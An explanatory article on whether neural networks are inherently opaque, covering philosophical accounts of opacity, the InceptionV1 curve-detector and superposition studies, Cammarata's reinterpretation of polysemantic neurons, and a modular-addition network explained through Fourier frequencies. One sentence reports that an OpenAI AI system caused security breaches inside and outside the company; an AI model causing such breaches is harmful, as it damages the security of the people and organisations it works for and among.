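# Are Neural Networks Inherently Black Boxes? The Evidence from Reverse-Engineering Them

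## What "black box" means and how the question can be tested

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Such networks recognise faces, translate between languages and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often call them black boxes, an engineering term for a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. The term fits imperfectly, because anyone who has a network's file can print every number in it and follow every multiplication. But people usually cannot explain why those multiplications give one answer and not another.

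In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call this lack the "interpretability gap", meaning the distance between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Researchers disagree about whether any obstacle to closing it is permanent.

### What a trained network is

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which sits in a hidden layer between the input and the output. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total to produce a single number. A common rule is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each weight determines how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same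 for every input. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces for a particular input, so it changes from one input to the next.

Training starts with random weights. The training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error in the output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No person chooses the final values. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the result to a plant. The grower sets the water, the light and the trellis, but the plant's exact shape is hard to predict or explain.

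### A network that anyone can read

Visible numbers can also be intelligible, as they are in a very small network that computes the logical operation XOR, or "exclusive or". Given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the network should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It needs only two hidden neurons to do this.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
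|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is right for all four input combinations. The neuron h1 counts how many inputs are on. The neuron h2 stays at zero unless both are on, in which case the output subtracts 2 from the count, leaving 0.

Researchers call "both inputs are on" a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. The two neurons and their connections form a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use "feature" for the internal part that represents the property, here h2. The two uses raise different questions, since one can discover that a network represents a property without knowing which part represents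 it.

The explanation can be tested by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes. If h2 only corrects the case where both inputs are on, then holding it at zero should spoil that case and no other. With h2 held at zero, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and only the last, for both inputs on, is wrong. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network computes, and researchers test it with interventions like this one.

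But the description "it computes XOR" is true only of the four inputs in the table. With inputs of 3 and 0, the network outputs −1, which is not a possible value of XOR. The weights specify a tent-shaped function, whose output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then falls at the same rate. This function matches XOR on those four inputs, so someone who checked only those would have an explanation that passed every test but misdescribed the network everywhere else.

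Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out, from a trained network's weights and activations, what computation the network performs. It attempts roughly what the last few paragraphs did for XOR, but on networks that nobody wrote by hand.

### Why the same reading fails on billions of weights

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) examines five properties that philosophers and engineers have blamed for opacity: size, continuous values, non-linear rules such as ReLU, hidden units with no assigned meaning, and training on one small batch of data after another. Søgaard took models generally regarded as transparent, such as small decision trees, added one property at a time, and asked whether an expert could still say why the model gives its outputs. Only size made that impossible. Two ReLU-like steps in a row are easy to trace. One such chain in the article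 returns x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 from there up to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. A very long chain is hard to trace, even though the arithmetic in each step is no harder. Søgaard proposes that no small model is opaque in this sense, though he grants that he has no proof that size is the only cause.

The XOR method does not work on a large language model, for three reasons. A person reading one weight per second would need about 32 years to read a billion of them, and could not keep them all in mind. The XOR network has only four possible inputs, whereas nobody can list all the texts that a language model may receive. The reader of the small network also had a definition of XOR to look for, and no comparable definition exists of what a language model computes when it summarises a contract.

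Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. A widely held explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. To separate the features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

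Current language models also have parts that the XOR network lacks. Most of these models are transformers, which split text into short pieces and keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Components called attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. A single answer can therefore depend on many heads and neurons in many layers, each of which changes the input to later layers.

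An explanation need not be as long as the thing it explains, however. Søgaard compares the task to summarising a novel, where a shorter summary leaves out more or gets more wrong. Engineers can often remove 19 of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million still has 50,000 left, so trimming alone does not produce a short summary. The question is whether large networks have summaries short enough for a person to follow and faithful enough to rely on, and their size alone does not answer it.

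### Secrecy, skill and the missing account

People can fail to explain a network's output for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in 2016. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* relates them to secrecy, the observer's skills and the system's complexity.

The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. A company that sells its model through an API (an application programming interface, which takes text in and sends text back) keeps the weights to itself, so the model is a black box to its customers. Publishing the weights would end that. A judge or a loan applicant without technical training would still learn little from them, but an expert witness could supply the missing knowledge. The question of whether networks are inherently opaque concerns a third kind of opacity, which would remain if an expert who had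 every weight and knew the field thoroughly still could not give an account that a person could follow.

Public discussion tends to confuse being unable to look inside a network with not yet fully understanding what is there. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher, recounts a university talk that included a slide describing AIs as black boxes because no one fully understands them. Henry replies that these are separate problems and draws a comparison with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does. The example supports the distinction, but it gives little reason to expect that access will quickly lead to understanding. However, the worm's diagram leaves out much that a network's file contains, above all the exact strength of each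 connection.

Whether a model counts as a black box also depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Facchini and Termine observe that neuroscientists who study vision can find neural networks more transparent than rule-based programs, because the networks show how brain-like parts might carry out vision. A biologist looking for the mechanism of a disease may get no more help from a simple decision tree than from a network.

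How a network came to have its weights is a separate question from how the trained network works. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even full access to the learning mechanism does not answer the first question. The XOR network can be understood without knowing how it was trained, so ignorance about training does not by itself make a trained network inexplicable.

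### Opaque to whom, and for how long

The rest of the dispute depends on a distinction that Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, drew in his work on computer simulations. Under his 2009 definition, which *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) examines, a process is opaque to a knower at a given time if the knower does not know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if the knower's nature makes it impossible to know them all. More time or a better instrument might remove ordinary opacity, but not essential opacity. Essential opacity is still relative to a kind of knower, so a different sort of mind might understand a process that no human could.

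Beisbart objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements of a computation are relevant, and whether the computation counts as opaque depends on that choice. A scientist can know all the steps if the computation is divided into a few large ones. No one can know them all if each addition is a separate step, but then it is doubtful that every step matters. The same problem arises with neural networks, since no one will ever check each multiplication behind a paragraph from a language model. If that is the standard, networks are essentially opaque, and so are weather forecasts. If the standard is an account of the main steps that correctly predicts the effect of ablations, experiments can test whether networks are opaque. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic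 Opacity*, also defends treating opacity as a matter of degree. That suits research in which explanations are usually partial.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit to the definition of opacity. In this version, a process is opaque if the responsible person cannot survey its steps in time to make use of them. Current language models are opaque by that measure to both users and engineers, and Schliesser thinks it far from obvious that anyone could always reconstruct the steps later. He sets aside whether the cause is physical reality or a judgement that looking would cost too much, which are close to the two answers that divide the field.

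### The limits hypothesis and the effort hypothesis

The limits hypothesis is the view that no amount of work will explain trained networks in terms people can use. Alvarado and Humphreys came close to this view in 2017, when they noted that some internal representations match no familiar concept in language and asked whether a few of them might be "permanently unknowable" (quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, 2026). AI researchers more often state a quantitative version, in which faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until the explanations are useless. Potts (2025) describes and disputes this version in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*.

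The effort hypothesis is the view that networks are explainable but remain opaque because people have done too little work or lacked good enough tools. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the optimistic core of this view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new examples.

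Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, defends the optimists by arguing that networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. The point about closed, deterministic systems is strong, because researchers can record every activation, rerun the same input and ablate any part, which no one can do with a living brain. The claim about design is weaker, because people designed the training procedure and the mechanism emerged from it.

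The two hypotheses make different predictions about what happens as research grows. Suppose many more people study one network with existing tools. If the effort hypothesis is right, the share of the network's behaviour that they can explain, at a fixed standard of faithfulness, should keep rising. If there is a limit, the share should rise while they explain the easy cases and then level off, with each further gain taking more work than the last. Under the effort hypothesis, better tools should also make explanations easier to produce and reach behaviour that older tools missed, whereas if there is a limit, they should mostly redescribe what remains unexplained.

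Scaling to larger models is the hardest test. If the effort hypothesis is right, methods that work on small networks should also work on large ones with a feasible amount of money, labor and automation. If the limits hypothesis is right, explanations will get longer as networks grow until nobody can use them, even if a machine writes them and every line is correct.

No single result can decide between the two hypotheses. A failed attempt is consistent with both, because a defender of the effort hypothesis can always say that more work was needed. A complete explanation of one small network refutes the claim that *all* trained networks resist explanation, but large networks might still resist it. The answer could also differ between behaviours within the same network. Evidence about the direction of progress is more useful, but a case provides it only if we know what the researchers set out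 to explain, how much work it took, how much they explained, how they tested the explanation and whether it held up. Williams and colleagues would add that two competing explanations are not proof of failure. Biologists do not expect a single correct way to divide an organism into parts, and a network may also have several useful decompositions.

### How much work has gone in

Counts of papers on mechanistic interpretability are low. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a database search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the topic in 2025 across three venues, a 3.7-fold increase, and suggests that the number could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. The two papers used different methods, so their counts can't be combined into a single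 trend.

These searches miss a lot of work, because companies post some of the best-known research on their own websites and researchers were doing mechanistic interpretability before it had that name. Barez and colleagues trace it from Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks spread concepts over several units through a 2014 study of what the layers of an image network detect. Even allowing generously for what the searches miss, mechanistic interpretability is a small part of a field whose largest conferences each accept thousands of papers a year.

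In his essay, Amodei argues for changing that. He writes that the conventional wisdom for decades was that models were inscrutable, but recent results had persuaded him that there was a real chance of success. Anthropic had by then found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. He guessed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so by his figures at most about 3 percent had been mapped. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give the work more resources and told academics that much of it can be done without huge amounts of computing power. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He also wanted controls on chip exports, which might give the research an extra year or two.

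Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose faults in advanced models, an "MRI for AI". Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 it should "reliably detect most model problems". Amodei has an interest in the matter, since his essay advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and states the company's hope of gaining a commercial advantage from the work. But it is easier to hold him to a dated forecast than to general optimism. He also describes a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of models. Interpretability could lose that race even if the effort hypothesis is true, because each network might be explicable given enough time but obsolete before researchers had finished explaining it.

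In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had looked into buying Goodfire, an interpretability company whose backers include Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times as staff scrambled over the summer to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

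A takeover price reflects what a buyer hopes to gain, and is a poor measure of research already done. OpenAI has also given Goodfire a more modest role. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, lists Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

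## InceptionV1: reading the neurons of an image model

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that researchers at Google introduced in 2014. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to sort images into a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. In 2018 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began trying to work out from the weights what its individual neurons compute. Nick Cammarata and others joined him, and over the next three years InceptionV1 became the standard test subject of early mechanistic interpretability. In 2026 Cammarata went back to it and concluded that he and his colleagues had misread some of their most influential evidence.

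The network is convolutional, so it applies the same neuron at every position in the image, and a neuron that detects curves can find one anywhere. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position. Layers have names such as 3b and 4e, and "4e:55" means neuron 55 in layer 4e.

### Three claims about neural networks

Most earlier work tried to explain a whole network's behaviour in simple terms. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) instead proposed spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and weights, and made three claims to justify this approach.

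- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and people can understand them. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Often the combination is just one neuron.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks have different tasks. The team called this universality.

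"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its three claims about neural networks as speculative. It compares them with the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, of which two survived and one was badly wrong.

If universality holds, researchers can use an explanation of one network to help explain the next, instead of starting over with each new model. Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for it was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other kind of low-level feature in four well-known image networks, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compares the pattern to the similar anatomies of animals and calls the recurrence of whole circuits the most remarkable part. But two kinds of simple features are weak evidence for a claim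 about circuits in general.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team's most thorough work concerns ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries at a particular orientation, and together they cover nearly every orientation. The team chose curve detectors as a middle case between edge detectors, which researchers already agreed exist in the first layers of image networks, and detectors for things as meaningful as heads, which many doubted exist in later layers. Curves are also easy to draw, and layer 3b is close enough to the input for a person to follow every connection back to the pixels.

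Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied these neurons in several independent ways in *Curve Detectors*. One was feature visualization, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise a neuron's activation. The result was always a curve, even when the researchers set the program to produce varied images. Because the program added only what raised the activation, this is evidence that curves themselves cause the neuron to fire, rather than something that tends to accompany them.

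A neuron may respond differently to real images than to artificial ones, so Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for one neuron, 3b:379, without seeing its activations. He used four groups: curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves facing more than 45 degrees away. The groups corresponded well to different ranges of activation. Many of the images that excited the neuron most were clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers could check this because a neuron's total before ReLU is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. This let them see which parts of each photograph had contributed to the sum, and those parts were the curves. The same method revealed faint curves in photographs that Cammarata had put in the "no curve" group, because after hundreds of images he had begun to see afterimages and could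 no longer trust his eyes.

The team then rotated photographs that excited one of the ten neurons. As the image turned, that neuron's activation faded and its neighbour's rose. They also drew their own curves, some of which produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles excited the neurons less than curves did, and activation rose as the researchers rounded the corners.

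The results were less clear at low activations. Neuron 3b:379 fires in about 11 percent of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases are not obviously curves. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They may be right, given the faint curves Cammarata missed, but they support this explanation of almost half the neuron's output with an argument instead of a count. The neurons are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a curve can shift their activation by several standard deviations.

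The team expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. Even at two months for every ten neurons, the 480 neurons of layer 3b alone would take eight years. However, *Curve Detectors* reports that they understood the basics at first glance, from a feature visualization and a handful of photographs. They spent the months ruling out other explanations and describing the details. The work needed to understand a network therefore depends heavily on how sure the researchers need to be.

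Olah and colleagues also saw a second low-level family across networks, the high-low frequency detectors, which nobody on the team had expected. These neurons fire when one side of a patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, as happens where a sharp object meets a blurred background. They were puzzling until someone saw the pattern. This makes them a useful counterexample to the concern that researchers find only what they look for. Success with curves might show only that, because a person would guess that an image network detects curves.

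### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Knowing what makes a neuron fire does not tell us how the network computes its activation. The curve detectors in 3b draw mainly on simpler line and curve detectors in the layer before. The weights between a simpler detector and a 3b detector with the same orientation form a 5-by-5 grid. The large positive weights trace out the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The 3b detector therefore adds up evidence, at each point along the curve, that the image contains a short piece of curve heading in the right direction. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers the total. For a 3b detector at another orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match.

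If this account is correct and complete, someone should be able to build a working curve detector from it without copying the original weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, using a small Python program to set all the weights in a five-layer replacement with hundreds of neurons. On drawings of curves, the handmade neurons approximate the original ones across a range of radii and orientations.

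This is a demanding test, because a vague or wrong account would not have produced a working detector. But the handmade version is not robust to colours and textures, which largely don't affect the natural neurons. The natural circuit also contains many small weights whose role the team did not understand, and some of them presumably provide this robustness. The explanation covers the core of the algorithm but omits part of what makes it useful on photographs.

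The team also found readable circuits deeper in the network. One spans four layers and recognises dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. A simpler design would have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and Olah's team was surprised that training had produced the better one. They also tested a related detector by ablation. When they removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

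### The cat-and-car neuron and the hidden car

Neuron 4e:55 responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that these had something in common, because feature visualization produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies, "not some subtle shared feature". They called the neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated inputs. If many neurons were polysemantic, circuits would be very hard to interpret, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relationships.

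A circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019 seemed to explain why such neurons exist. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of a patch with windows at the top. The network spreads this signal over several neurons in the next layer that appear to detect dogs, although it could have passed the signal to another car neuron. Since the network had already detected cars cleanly, the mixing, which they called superposition, looked like a strategy rather than a failure to tell cars from dogs.

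Two neurons could represent three features. As a toy example, suppose neuron A fires at 1 for one breed of dog, neuron B fires at 1 for another, and both fire at 1 for a car. Later neurons can then recover all three features.

first breed = ReLU(A − B)

second breed = ReLU(B − A)

car = ReLU(A + B − 1)

Two neurons now represent three features. The last line is the same calculation as neuron h2 in the XOR network. The scheme fails when both breeds appear in one photograph, because the result is the same as for a car, but that seldom happens. A larger layer could represent far more features than it has neurons, because a layer with *n* neurons has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

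Superposition also seemed to explain why almost no neuron made sense in the network's last layer before its output. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), puts the accepted estimate of understandable neurons in that layer at about 5 percent. A late layer has to represent a great many specific things, so one would expect a network to run out of neurons there.

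Many researchers came to treat the mixing of features in single neurons as established and worked on tools to undo it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, presented a method that splits a polysemantic neuron into purer features by identifying the circuits that feed it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and found that some neurons that look uninterpretable on their own help represent interpretable features. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models had found polysemantic ones. It also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, since a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons.

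### What the cat and the car have in common

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the hypothesis is wrong for InceptionV1. Cammarata calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis. It extends the argument to large language models, using figures that other researchers dispute, but the image experiments can be judged separately.

In his new account, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and the front of a car, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also reports. According to 雷峰网, the neuron also fires at the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped sprays from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, push its total below zero.

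The article traces the original mistake to feature visualization. A program that can change any pixel will add whatever raises the activation, and because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs, the images included whiskers and fur as well as the shape. Cammarata constrained the program to produce images that excite the neuron by the same route through the network as real photographs do. He also looked at what suppresses the neuron most strongly, which the earlier work on 4e:55 had not focused on. ReLU replaces these negative totals with zero, so later layers never receive them, but the totals help show which distinction the neuron makes.

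The fireboat is the best evidence that the neuron responds to V shapes, because that hypothesis predicts that it will fire at a jet of water and "cats or cars" does not. But the V-shape hypothesis also has to explain why the neuron fires at cats' legs, which were on the original list. To meet a standard like the one for curve detectors, researchers would also need to test the neuron on drawings of bare V shapes at many widths and angles, and hand-sort a sample of images that includes weak activations. Without these tests, we can't rule out that "V shape" describes the strongest activations well but the rest poorly.

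The reinterpretation of the hidden car is more damaging to superposition because it concerns the mechanism itself. If the network stores a car across several dog neurons to retrieve it later, some later neuron must retrieve it, as the neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) does in the toy example. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads the combination. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in print.

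雷峰网 reports that Cammarata used automated agents to trace and ablate the circuit, and that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera squarely and look the same on both sides, such as a dog looking into the lens or the front of a car. The neurons looked like dog detectors because ImageNet has far more dogs than cars, so feature visualization kept producing dogs. Their output feeds later circuits for both dogs and cars.

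The search found nothing later in the network that uses this one hidden feature, but it may have missed something, and superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. Even so, this circuit was the field's main worked example from a real network. If Cammarata is right about it, the case for superposition in InceptionV1 loses its clearest direct evidence and rests on how confusing the neurons look.

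### Retraining the network

Cammarata attributes the last layer's problems to the network's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that its designers chose before training. He thinks flaws in the 2014 design made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made them look worse than they were. Olah's team had noticed related trouble in the first layer, where some neurons were messy. They suspected that these neurons had not been trained properly, since InceptionV1 predates techniques that make deep networks much easier to train.

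Cammarata added later architectural improvements to the network and retrained it, keeping the model size and training data the same. He reports that people can easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the new version's last layer. He calls this version the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. In 2020, Olah had challenged the field to fully understand one such network, with InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate.

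Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will mix more features in each neuron, because it has fewer neurons to fit them into. He found that the small versions were readable too, but cruder. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

雷峰网 describes a more extreme experiment in which Cammarata cut only layer 3b, from 480 neurons to 10, and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten curve detectors, and two others detected circles.

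The range of sizes is stronger evidence than the squeezed layer. Superposition works when features, such as cars and dogs, rarely occur together, but curves and edges occur together in almost every photograph. The result for 3b therefore leaves open whether neurons mix the rarer, more specific features of later layers. The retrained last layers are more direct evidence against such mixing, provided that the ratings of their neurons are sound.

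### Recursive generalization

Even in networks that Cammarata considers clean, some neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. He explains most of these cases by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first comes to respond to one thing, then to something related to it, and then to something related to that. The last thing may have nothing in common with the first.

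His example comes from a language model, where one neuron first detected the letters "iy". It later also detected "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated triggers, "iy" and "do it yourself". 雷峰网 gives a visual example, in which a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. It comes to respond to other yellow things because of their colour, round objects because of their shape, and dogs in flower fields because of the setting, and eventually to broccoli.

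Superposition and recursive generalization can produce equally strange lists of triggers for a neuron. Under superposition the grouping is arbitrary. The network could have put the car with birds instead of dogs, so knowing one trigger doesn't help us guess the others. In recursive generalization, each trigger is linked to an earlier one, and researchers can recover the link by saving copies of the network during training and tracking how the neuron changes.

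That record is essential because a determined person can link almost any two things through a chain of associations. Someone could invent "yellow, then round, then found in fields" after seeing the broccoli, but it becomes a strong explanation if the saved copies show the triggers appearing in that order. Cammarata writes that the idea first appeared in a 2021 paper he worked on, before he had watched neurons grow during training, and that it has held up everywhere he has looked since. Predicting a neuron's next offshoot from a half-trained network would be an even better test.

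The theory also offers a different explanation for polysemanticity, but someone who sees the "iy" neuron fire still has to look at the text to find out which trigger caused it.

### Who judged the neurons, and which network they belong to

The figure of 99 to 100 percent depends on who judged the neurons "easily interpretable" and how strictly. Cammarata reports the percentage in his summary without naming the raters or the rule they used, and he warns against treating any single score for cleanliness as precise. In his earlier work on one curve detector, by contrast, he labelled more than 800 images without seeing the activations, then compared his labels with them. For a whole layer, the natural equivalent would be to give each neuron's description to people with no stake in the theory and ask them to predict which new photographs will make it fire.

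Scoring neurons automatically is another way to remove the researcher's judgement, and it makes networks easier to compare. Network Dissection, a benchmark for image networks from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), checks whether the parts of an image where a neuron fires coincide with parts that people have labelled with a concept such as "road" or "car". CSAIL researchers used it to follow neurons through training, and found that they move from simple concepts like "road" to more complex ones like "car". When the researchers retrained an object-recognition network to recognise scenes, a dog detector became a waterfall detector. The method's weakness is its fixed list of concepts. A neuron that detects V shapes, or objects facing the camera, could score badly because its concept isn't on the list.

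The new percentage also reflects two changes, because the 99 to 100 percent comes from new tools applied to an improved network. InceptionV1's poor reputation came from old tools applied to the original 2014 design. 雷峰网 reports that the new tools alone make the original much more readable. But Cammarata also finds that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so better tools can't explain all of the improvement.

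*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that a widely available copy of the network differed slightly from the original in one type of layer, and that this difference significantly altered the model's behaviour. The researchers corrected it before running their experiments, to make sure they were studying the same network as Olah's team. Cammarata's retrained versions have new weights throughout, so understanding them does not explain why the original network gave a particular photograph a particular label.

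They bear on whether such networks *must* be opaque. A network of the same size, trained on the same data, seems to be readable from end to end. If so, neither the number of neurons nor the task forces a network to be opaque. For the original design, Cammarata's case rests on the two famous examples and on the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained copy. He followed these neurons through training and found that they had expanded to cover neighbouring things rather than collecting unrelated ones. Most of the 2014 network's last layer still hasn't been explained in the way the ten curve detectors have.

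## Modular addition: a small network explained almost completely

Researchers have come closer to a complete explanation with a network far smaller than InceptionV1. It does modular addition, which here means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. People do the same with 12 instead of 113 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

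In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on this task. The task has only 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113), so they could check the network's answer to every one. They trained it on 30 percent of the questions and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon got every training question right but did badly on the others, because it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it on the same questions, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100 percent. This delayed generalisation, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, is called "grokking". Memorised answers don't help with new questions, so by then the weights had to contain a general method of adding.

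### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that the network relied on only five of the 56 possible frequencies.

The waves come from placing the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number n sits at an angle of w × n, where w = 2πk/113. The numbers go round in order when k is 1, while at k = 50 each number sits 50 places on from the one before. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. Full turns don't change a position on the circle, so a sum lands at the same point as its remainder after division by 113.

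The network first looks up the cosine and sine of each input's angle. Its attention heads and neurons then combine these values using two identities from school trigonometry.

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights use a third identity to give every possible answer c a score.

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

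For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, which happens only for the correct c. The network adds the scores from its different frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

Suppose a is 60 and b is 70. The sum is 130, and the remainder is 17. The table gives the scores of four possible answers at two frequencies.

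| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 0.998 | −0.94 | 0.06 |
| 69 | −0.97 | 0.998 | 0.03 |
| 26 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.87 |

With k = 1 alone, 18 scores almost as well as 17, so a tiny error in the weights could change the answer. Switching to k = 50 gives 18 a low score but brings 69 just as close to 17. Because 113 is prime, every frequency has this weakness, and the choice of k only changes which wrong answers come close. Using both frequencies together widens the gap between 17 and the closest wrong answer from less than 0.002 to 0.13. This network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, 17 scores 5 and the closest wrong answers, 1 and 33, score about 2.6.

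### Testing the explanation

Sums of these five waves account for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Experiments that removed parts of the computation give better evidence that the network uses the waves. When Nanda and colleagues removed all but the five frequencies from the scores, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70 percent. When they instead removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

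They also found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing all 433 activations with the formula's output left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by 3 percent, which is negligible because the original loss was minute.

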